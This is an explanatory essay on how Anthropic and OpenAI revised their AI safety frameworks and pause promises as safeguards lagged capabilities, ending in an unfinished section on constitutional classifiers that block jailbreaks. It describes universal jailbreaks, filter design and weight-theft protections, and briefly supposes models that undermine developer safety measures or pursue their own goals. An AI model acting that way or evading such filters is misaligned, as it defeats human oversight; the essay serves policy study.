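# Lowering Safeguard Requirements When Safety Research Falls Behind AI Capabilities

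## Capability tiers and the 2023 promises to pause

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities its future models might gain and which protections it will have ready before it builds or releases a model with them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. No law required either document. Each company promised, in its own terms, to hold its models back if its protections fell behind them.

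Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, in some cases while a model was nearing a danger threshold and the safeguards required at that threshold were unfinished. These revisions raise the question of what the original promises achieved. A promise to pause might work by making a company pause, or by leading a company that wants to avoid a pause to hire security engineers and fund safety research earlier than it otherwise would.

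### How a safety framework works

The idea came largely from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals for most of 2023. It had been advising several parties on such policies, and it published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. The account credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking, and Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with help on the framing.

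A framework starts from a threat. One of METR's examples was biological weapons: a skilled biologist could probably already build one, and a future chatbot might guide a would-be terrorist through the same laboratory work. From the threat, the developer derives a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which its ordinary protections stop being enough. Nobody can tell in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so the developer also needs a test that gives warning before the danger arrives. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. The last part of the framework covers what happens if the model is ready before the safeguards are. METR thought a good policy should state whether the developer was prepared to pause further improvements until its protections caught up. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check compliance,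 and it opposed rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

Required safeguards protect against either misuse or theft. Misuse safeguards stop a customer or an employee from getting dangerous help from the model. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and running automatic filters that catch jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block). Theft safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines, without the filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing. Anthropic (2023) estimated in its policy that less than 1% of the original training cost would almost certainly be enough to remove the refusals.

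The two kinds also have different consequences when they are late. In METR's bioweapons example, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building models of that kind until its security was good enough.

### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

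Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, the level for systems that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers.

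A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed an early ability to act and copy itself without human help. For the second criterion, Anthropic listed sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads between poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for misuse. It was still developing those tests with biosecurity experts and acknowledged disagreement about which threats were realistic.

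ASL-3 required stronger safeguards than Anthropic then had. Anthropic had to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal the model's weights, and impossible for states to do so "without significant expense". It could release the model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get help with causing a catastrophe, and failed. Anthropic called these requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

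In bold type on the second page, Anthropic wrote that by following the ASL scheme it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The promise applied "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards required for a model's level. Anthropic used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

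Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures lagged, and it repeated the point to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The policy was more direct. Its initial commitments included pausing training before a model's abilities outran the security measures already in place, so a reader in 2023 had good reason to take the pause as a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the 2023 document as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

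The policy also explained what would trigger a pause. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model's effective compute could then grow fourfold between two tests and still be below the dangerous level when a test triggered.

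If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level were ready, training could continue. If they were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. If it found that the model was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. A warning system designed to trigger early needs such an option, but it meant that, from the first version of the policy, Anthropic itself could decide that a triggered test was too cautious and replace it.

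Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that customers would keep the models they already had. Changes to the policy needed board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up as part of its governance. It expected a "substantial loosening" of the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it measured danger against a world without other advanced AI, and that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. In October 2024 it adopted a broader provision on competitors.

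Much of the hardest work lay beyond ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. Its rough sketch of ASL-4 included security beyond that of the strongest technology companies, which would probably take new research and several years of planning. It also included an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine its developer's safety measures, which nobody knew how to make. Some of the safeguards therefore depended on unsolved scientific problems, and funding could not guarantee solutions by a given date.

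### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) based its rules on a model's score of low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. For weapons, a high score meant, among other things, that a person with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, could use the model to create a threat. A critical score meant that anyone could use it to create a known threat.

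OpenAI was to score each model twice in every category, once without its safeguards and once with them. The rules on release and further development depended on the score with safeguards, which OpenAI called the post-mitigation score.

| Score with safeguards in place | May OpenAI release the model? | May OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
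| Critical | No | No |

OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed release only for models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below", and further development only for models scoring "high" or below. More than a year later, OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still described these rules as current.

This arrangement differs from Anthropic's in ways that affect how easily a pause could arise. Anthropic assessed what a model could do with its safeguards removed, then required a fixed list of protections. OpenAI scored the danger that remained with safeguards in place, so the score depended partly on a judgement of their quality. OpenAI also defined deployment as release for outside use, whereas Anthropic's deployment rules covered its own staff as well. OpenAI promised to harden its security against theft by the time any model scored high without safeguards, but it did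 not say what would happen if the hardening came late. Only a critical score stopped development, and even then OpenAI exempted work that made the model safer.

OpenAI described pausing as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)", and it wanted its internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend the least disruptive measures that would be sufficient. The group had no veto. The chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, and the board of directors could reverse them. In a hypothetical example OpenAI gave of the process, researchers discover a better way of prompting a model, and new forecasts put a system still in training at the critical level for cybersecurity within six months. The company pauses that system's training until it has protections that bring the score down to high. The protections arrive and an outside auditor confirms them, but OpenAI gave no example in which they do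 not arrive.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework as better than expected, but thought that its critical thresholds looked too high and that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

### What the promise was for

Anthropic stated the purpose most clearly on the day it published its policy, writing that the possibility of a pause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues" because solving them would unlock further scaling. If other leading developers adopted the same standard, competition might push companies to solve safety problems, in what Anthropic called a "race to the top". METR made the same argument in more general terms. It said a policy required a developer to succeed at security work and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend) "if it wants to keep scaling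 up AI capabilities" past the danger point, but did not replace that work. METR accepted that for extreme capabilities the work could take long and unpredictable amounts of time, and that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, described how this might play out years into the future. In his scenario, developers reach models that might be able to seize control from people. They must then show that they understand the inside of a model well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. Developers that fail to show this remain blocked from scaling, which forces them to move resources into interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

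In October 2023, Christiano wrote that he thought even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around key protections and raising the odds of a pause if those protections came too slowly. He estimated that very good policies, well carried out, might cut the danger tenfold, but he insisted that they were no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote the same month that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause at once under government regulation. Since that was not an available option, he valued scaling policies because optimists and pessimists could agree on them. He thought that once people accepted that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about the conditions later.

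Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gave a more exact account of his aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalled that the first goal was a forcing function, a public requirement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. He also hoped to test practices that could inform regulation and to build agreement about the risks. He listed a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". In his view, the forcing function did not need an ironclad commitment, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself linked to safety. He wrote this on the day Anthropic removed its promise to pause, during a dispute over whether the promise had ever been binding, which is a reason to read his account with some care. The 2023 documents support him on the forcing function, which Anthropic and METR both described at the time. They fit less well with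 the idea that embarrassment was enough, because they stated that the penalty for late safeguards was a halt.

Once the penalties become burdensome, embarrassment is easier for a company to escape than a halt. A halt forces the company to finish the work or lose months of progress. To avoid embarrassment, it can change the published standard and explain why, as long as its staff, customers and critics accept the explanation.

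### The problem of rivals, and the early critics

The designers foresaw that a careful company might stop while careless ones carried on, so METR suggested writing some flexibility into the policies. A developer could continue scaling only if it believed that the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind all developers, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR expected developers to keep working on their safeguards to avoid having to admit this.

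Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management and technical standards, called the idea the "white knight clause" in *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) and said that it killed the commitments around it. He argued that any company can persuade itself that it is safer than its competitors and decide that the world needs it to race ahead. He doubted that a duty to inform the authorities would deter much, since a government alert enough to act on such a warning would not have left the matter to a company. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

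Campos's other main complaint was that Anthropic's wording was vague. Nuclear regulators set a limit on how often a reactor core may be damaged and require operators to show that their designs meet it. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own outside the laboratory, and Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a number, he argued, nobody could hold the company to account afterwards. His reasoning still holds, whatever one thinks of his alternative, because a threshold described only in words leaves the developer to decide when its model has reached it.

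In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed whether such a policy describes what a company expects to do or binds it to do something. Habryka suspected that a company would promise very little if it thought it could never take a promise back. He saw the undefined ASL-4 section of Anthropic's policy as an IOU for the most important decisions, and said the policy had no real "teeth". Greenblatt agreed that publishing a policy made it harder to weaken safety later, which he considered mostly a benefit. He was less hopeful than Christiano, and thought a fivefold cut in risk more plausible than a tenfold one. The two roughly agreed on a 60% chance that Anthropic would fill in ASL-4 within two years if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka also doubted that anyone could design a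 safety test that would hold up against billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure.

Others rejected the idea of leaving the pause to the company at all. One reader, replying to Hubinger, defended an open letter from earlier in 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for an immediate pause. The reader wrote that the competitive pressure that drives scaling also discourages a company from pausing alone, and pushes one that does pause to restart as soon as possible. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), the researcher Nate Soares judged that none of the policies companies had given the British government was close to adequate, though some were clearly better than others. Even Christiano, who welcomed Anthropic's policy, pointed out that the company's own board approved any changes to it and that effective independent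 oversight would be better.

METR and Christiano, who supported the promises, agreed with critics that voluntary promises would not be enough. The two sides disagreed about what would happen in the meantime, while companies still set their own rules and safeguards were behind schedule.

### A six-month gap

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will cross a bioweapons threshold in 12 months. Under its framework, it must first have security strong enough to keep criminal groups from stealing the weights, but the security team needs 18 months to build it. Such a situation is plausible. OpenAI warned in its framework that hardening security takes lead time, and its hypothetical example allowed only six months between the forecast and the danger. The developer has six ways to close the gap.

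1. Speed up the research. The company moves people and money into security until an 18-month job takes 12. This is the outcome the designers hoped for, and it is possible only where the obstacle is effort. No amount of hiring guarantees a scientific discovery by a set date.

2. Pause. The company holds its models below the threshold from month 12 to month 18. It pays in lost sales and in ground given up to rivals, unless they stop too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked how developers could agree to stop together when one of them discovers a dangerous capability.

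3. Lower the safeguard. The company rewrites the security standard so that whatever is ready at month 12 will meet it, for instance by taking one class of attacker off the list.

4. Raise or reread the threshold. The company can rewrite the threshold so that it takes a more capable model to cross it. Or it can leave the words alone and conclude that the test results do not show a crossing. The incentive to do this is strong. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic itself later argued that costly safeguards, or even a pause, had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds.

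5. Make the rule conditional on rivals. The standard stays on paper, but the company may fall short of it if a competitor goes ahead without comparable protections.

6. Drop the rule. The company removes the requirement, perhaps putting a public goal or a report on its risks in its place.

Speeding up and pausing leave the rule unchanged, while the other four change it. A change can be justified, for example if the original safeguard targeted the wrong danger or if the test was oversensitive, which Anthropic's first policy allowed for. A correction is easier to believe when a company makes it well before any model is near the threshold than when it makes it in month 11. It also matters whether the company can point to something it has learned about the risk, or only to what it would lose by waiting.

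Companies can also combine these responses, which makes the promise harder to judge. For example, fear of a pause might cut the security work from 18 months to 14, and the developer might then relax the standard to cover the remaining two-month shortfall. The developer would not have kept its original promise, but it would finish the security work four months sooner than it would have without making one.

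## October 2024: Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, after a year of using the first version. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes version 2.0 as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" to risk that keeps the core commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, and the company had judged them well short of any threshold that would require stronger safeguards. It first released a model under ASL-3 safeguards seven months later, in May 2025.

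The main provisions changed as follows. A looser rule can still be a better one, if the old rule demanded the wrong thing.

| Provision | September 2023 | October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Threshold: the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Threshold: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Clearer |
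| Cyberattacks | Part of the misuse threshold for ASL-3 | Under study, with no threshold | Looser |
| Acting and copying itself without help | Passing half of a set of tasks triggers ASL-3 | Passing a checkpoint triggers more tests and faster preparation | Looser |
| Speeding up AI research | Mentioned only in the sketch of ASL-4 | Threshold requiring at least ASL-3 security | Stricter |
| Testing interval | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold rise, or six months of other improvements | Looser |
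| Margin between test and danger | Sixfold | No fixed size | Looser |
| Burden of proof | A model moves up if it triggers a test | A model moves up unless Anthropic can show that it is well short of the threshold | Stricter |
| ASL-3 security | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | A list of attackers to stop, without states that target Anthropic | Clearer, but looser on states |
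| ASL-3 deployment | Listed measures, including dozens of hours of expert attacks per subject | Anthropic must show that its protections withstand persistent misuse | Looser |
| Late safeguards | Pause training | Temporary substitutes for the current model, and a pause on training equal or stronger ones | Looser for the current model |
| Competitors | Exception for an extreme emergency | Exception if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Looser |
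| Oversight | Board approves changes to the policy | Adds a yearly outside review of procedure, protection for staff who report breaches, and notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Stricter |

### Testing, and four lapses

Anthropic gave its fullest reasons for the changes to testing. On reviewing its first year, Anthropic disclosed four lapses:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
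- It had replaced the sample tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment.
- Some tests had left out standard ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

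In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule it had missed. It doubled the three-month testing interval, explaining in the change log that the deadline had forced teams to keep running tests when they should have been improving them. It stopped naming particular tests in the policy because the best ones changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. It dropped the sixfold margin because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to determine how large a margin should be. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, Anthropic tightened its practice and began to track such gaps.

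Experience with testing explains the longer interval between tests well. The missing margin matters more, because the 2023 promise to pause relied on early warning. By October 2024 Anthropic had found that it could not design tests with a known margin, so the problem was in the science of measurement and had little to do with safeguards.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the changes on the day of the update in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but he found a loophole. Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. If it checked every two months, it might check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half.

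Stein-Perlman also doubted Anthropic's statement that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Anthropic had written in its own Claude 3 report that better methods could raise the model's measured abilities "quite substantially". An Anthropic researcher who had worked on the update replied in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the underestimate was significant, but that the model was too far from the thresholds for it to matter. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that narrower claim. He withdrew a more serious charge, that Anthropic had misreported its own autonomy threshold, after another commenter found that the 2023 text described the listed tasks as placeholders.

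Anthropic partly made up for the lost margin by shifting the burden of proof. Before continuing under ASL-2, staff now had to write a report arguing that the model was far from every threshold. They had to identify the likely ways it could cause a catastrophe, test a version without its refusals, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not make the case, even if only because the evidence was uncertain, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed a threshold.

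The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer with the update. The two would share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but needed neither body's approval. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader objected that the trigger now depended on the chief executive's judgement rather than on tests fixed beforehand. Another answered that the old policy had not fully specified any test either, nor required Anthropic to design its tests before training began. That is a fair reading of the 2023 text, but the update left out the old policy's pass mark for autonomy, which an outsider could quote, and did not replace it.

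### Which abilities count

Anthropic dropped the pass mark because it had changed its mind about the danger. It wrote that it had originally made autonomy a trigger so that it would have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that a model able to do two-to-eight-hour software tasks alone would not need ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 rules would have barred Anthropic from training such a model further without ASL-3 security. Under the new policy, it only aimed to have met that security standard, or to be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached that level. Anthropic did not attribute this change to testing experience or unfinished safeguards, and its change log gave no evidence for its new view of the threat.

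In its place, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model could cross it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic or causing a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run another threefold. Multiplied together, these meant that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

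Stein-Perlman found several weaknesses in this number. Companies cannot observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from noisy test scores. By the time a company sees a thousandfold rise over the past year, its progress will be faster still. Reaching the threshold also takes more than a doubling in the pace of research. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods have to yield an almost 300-fold gain in a year, up from 8.4-fold. He calculated that methods would have to advance at 2.7 times their normal rate.

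Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards for this threshold were unfinished. It required at least ASL-3 security but expected to also need protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing its own goals. It would specify both when a model reached the autonomy checkpoint. These problems had helped make ASL-4 hard to define in 2023.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the whole update a shift from precise definitions to vague descriptions. In a criticism quoted beneath *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it compared the old 50% pass mark with the new threshold for AI research and warned that Anthropic could shift its thresholds as its models improved. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. The comparison is slightly off, because the two thresholds measure different abilities.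 The change for autonomy itself was larger than SaferAI's example suggests, because the new policy replaced a numerical trigger for stronger safeguards with a checkpoint that triggered none. Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer but said the old one had never been very precise, because its tasks were only illustrations.

Two other changes had less effect on the immediate rules. For weapons, Anthropic now specified that it meant people with an undergraduate science degree or similar, with money and up to a year to spend, but no specialist expertise. It would compare what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. Stein-Perlman did not consider this weaker, except that it might leave out groups with moderate expertise. For cyberattacks, Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear and that the same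 abilities might help defenders. Here unfinished research does explain the looser rule, though the open problem was as much how dangerous the ability would be as how to guard against it.

### From listed measures to a standard

The two versions differ most in how they describe the ASL-3 safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic committed to keeping sensitive weights in central storage, letting staff reach them only through controlled software, limiting how many queries each set of credentials could make, and setting decoys for intruders. In 2024 it replaced most of this with broad requirements to control access, watch for attacks and audit the results. Much of the detail survived on a separate web page, where Anthropic described plans that included fake model weights as decoys and approval by more than one person for access to the real ones. Anthropic said many of these measures were already in place.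 But it labelled the descriptions "non-binding", so although the security work continued, the company was no longer committed to particular methods.

Anthropic described its other change to the security standard as a clarification of which attackers it covered. The new standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten private groups with state-level resources, which the 2023 policy had also excluded. But the 2023 policy had still required that theft be expensive even for states, and the new one did not, so the change lowered the standard on that point while making it clearer overall. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not make such attackers much more dangerous, and it promised further tests to confirm this. The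 new standard also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, an exclusion that Anthropic widened in May 2025.

Stein-Perlman thought the new security standard was no weaker overall, because he found both versions vague. He noticed that Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and related work, but had already reported about 8% in May 2024. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures after the research organisation RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list.

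The deployment standard lost more of its detail. The 2023 policy had required testing by expert attackers, but Anthropic now had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously useful help consistently. The new policy didn't specify how many hours testing should take, how much access attackers should have or what counted as a pass, because the right answers would depend on how well Anthropic could monitor use and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic no longer had to keep logs for at least 30 days, only for as long as proved necessary. For its own staff and other trusted users, access controls and monitoring could now replace intensive testing by expert attackers.

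Unfinished safeguard research explains this change better than experience with testing does. In October 2024, Anthropic's teams were still building the deployment safeguards. They planned automatic filters to scan prompts and answers in real time, a slower check by a more capable model, and a procedure for retraining the filters whenever somebody found a new jailbreak. Anthropic called layering such defences an area of active research. A company that does not yet know which filters work has good reason to promise a result and leave the method open, but this also lets the company decide what result is good enough.

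Stein-Perlman moved between these two considerations. At first he complained that the new security standard read like a list of themes. He changed his mind after a commenter replied that it was more exact about whom to defend against and how to check the defences. He wrote that tying a company to particular measures would waste resources, since nobody knew which would matter most. He still thought that the policy failed the "LeCun test". A policy passes this test if it would keep a company safe even when carried out by someone who dismissed the dangers. The test is named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk from AI. The standard leaves so much to judgement that it depends on the honesty of whoever applies it, and Stein-Perlman wanted outside auditors with real power.

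An Anthropic employee answered that no outside organisation could yet do the job. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic could give METR better access and let it publish what it found. A member of METR's staff wrote that METR had limited capacity, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Anthropic had committed to a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the reviewer would not have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

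### When the safeguards are late

The first policy aimed to stop training before a dangerous model existed. Version 2.0 also covered the case where Anthropic already had such a model without the required safeguards in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve temporary measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but were quicker to set up. For a deployed model, Anthropic might block some answers or send questions on dangerous subjects to a weaker model. For security, it might keep the model's weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose.

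If no temporary measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model or, for security problems, delete its weights. This was a firmer commitment than in 2023, when executives only had to consider deletion. Anthropic expected such steps to be rare.

The policy still included a pause. Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Under these rules, a developer whose security team is six months behind has a seventh option, which is to use its existing model under a stopgap while it finishes the permanent defences. This is no less safe if the stopgap really is as good as those defences. However, the two executives who would decide whether it was as good are also the ones whom a delay would hurt. Anthropic did not say that it wrote these rules because its safeguards might be late, but the rules would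 matter only in that case.

### A wider exception for competitors

Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception covered only an imminent catastrophe that AI could help stop. The equivalent passage in version 2.0, a footnote to the rule on policy changes, is much easier to trigger. It applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

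An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, and the catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic replaced its duty to consult governments with a promise to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. It also added an obligation to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own. This brought the clause closer to the one METR had proposed in 2023, though without METR's stricter conditions.

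The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 statement that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Anthropic still measured weapons risk against the world of 2023, so a rival's recklessness would not change whether a model counted as dangerous, but it could now change what Anthropic had to do about that model. The argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI adopted a version of this argument in April 2025.

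Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but that it confused two situations. A company that stays behind its rivals and copies their lower standards may add little danger, while one that lowers its standards to win a race may add a great deal. The second company would have to defend itself by arguing that the world would be worse off if someone reckless won, not that it added little risk. He wanted any company making that argument to warn plainly of the danger, for example by stating how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

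The wording of the wider exception concerns rivals, so neither unfinished research nor testing experience explains it. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the log of "most notable changes" attached to the policy mentions it. GovAI later concluded that the clause had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had "always had language in there" about revising key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is true only of the policy from October 2024 onwards, because in the first version a competitor's weaker rules alone would not have triggered the exception.

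### The promise to define ASL-4

Version 2.0 also loosened a deadline. In 2023 Anthropic had committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This meant that before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would decide which capabilities required ASL-4 and which tests would warn of them. Anthropic made this promise so that it would always have rules for its next model, even though it could not write all the rules at once.

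In October 2024 Anthropic wrote only that it was working on thresholds for ASL-4 and would add them to the policy. It would test a model against them before deploying the model under ASL-3, so the thresholds now had to be ready by release rather than by the start of training. Anthropic did not list this among the notable changes either. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post noticed it and asked whether the company had removed the requirement.

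Anthropic added some definitions in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It created a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a state program with moderate resources. It also split the threshold for AI research into AI R&D-4, for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In a marked-up copy of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below.

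The change drew wider attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported that the company had released the model without publicly defining ASL-4, which it had once promised to do. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. An Anthropic employee called the claim false on LessWrong. The employee wrote that the policy clearly specified the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release and found that it had reached neither.

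Lovely accepted that the thresholds existed and added Anthropic's response to his article. He maintained that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, and that the policy did not contain them. For CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote only that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards and would explain later what those involved. Another commenter noticed that AI R&D-4, despite its number, required no more than ASL-3 security. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to argue that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but would not have to apply ASL-4 protections. The staff member agreed that the terminology was confusing but denied that Anthropic had dropped ASL-4.

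Each side was partly right. Anthropic had defined higher thresholds and run tests for them before the release, which was much of what it had promised in 2023. But it had also withdrawn the promise, and it had not worked out the safeguards. GovAI wrote in 2026 that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined". The most likely reason is unfinished research, since so much of the 2023 sketch depended on unsolved problems. Unfinished research is a weaker reason for dropping the deadline on thresholds and tests, because Anthropic largely produced those in time for the launch. That deadline had required the company to start work on the harder level before it could benefit from reaching the easier one.

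## Early 2025: the jailbreak defences built to meet a deadline

Anthropic did much better at meeting its ASL-3 deployment standard than at defining ASL-4. When it wrote the first version of the standard in 2023, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's refusals on most questions in a subject. Anyone with one could use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company had "committed to solve the challenging technical problem" of ending this easy access. By February 2025 it had filters that took skilled attackers dozens of hours to defeat, and in May it began running a later version on its newest model. This is the strongest evidence that a promise to pause can produce safety research a company would otherwise have skipped or put off.

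### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes examples of both allowed and prohibited questions and answers, and the researchers translate and reword these to create more.

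The researchers use these examples and a stock of harmless text to train two more language models as classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One checks the user's question. As the main model writes its answer, the other repeatedly estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set level. A prompt that gets around the main model's own training therefore also has to get past both classifiers.

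The classifiers are quick to change because they are trained from written rules. To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because the classifiers learn from them not to block ordinary chemistry homework.

### Testing the filters

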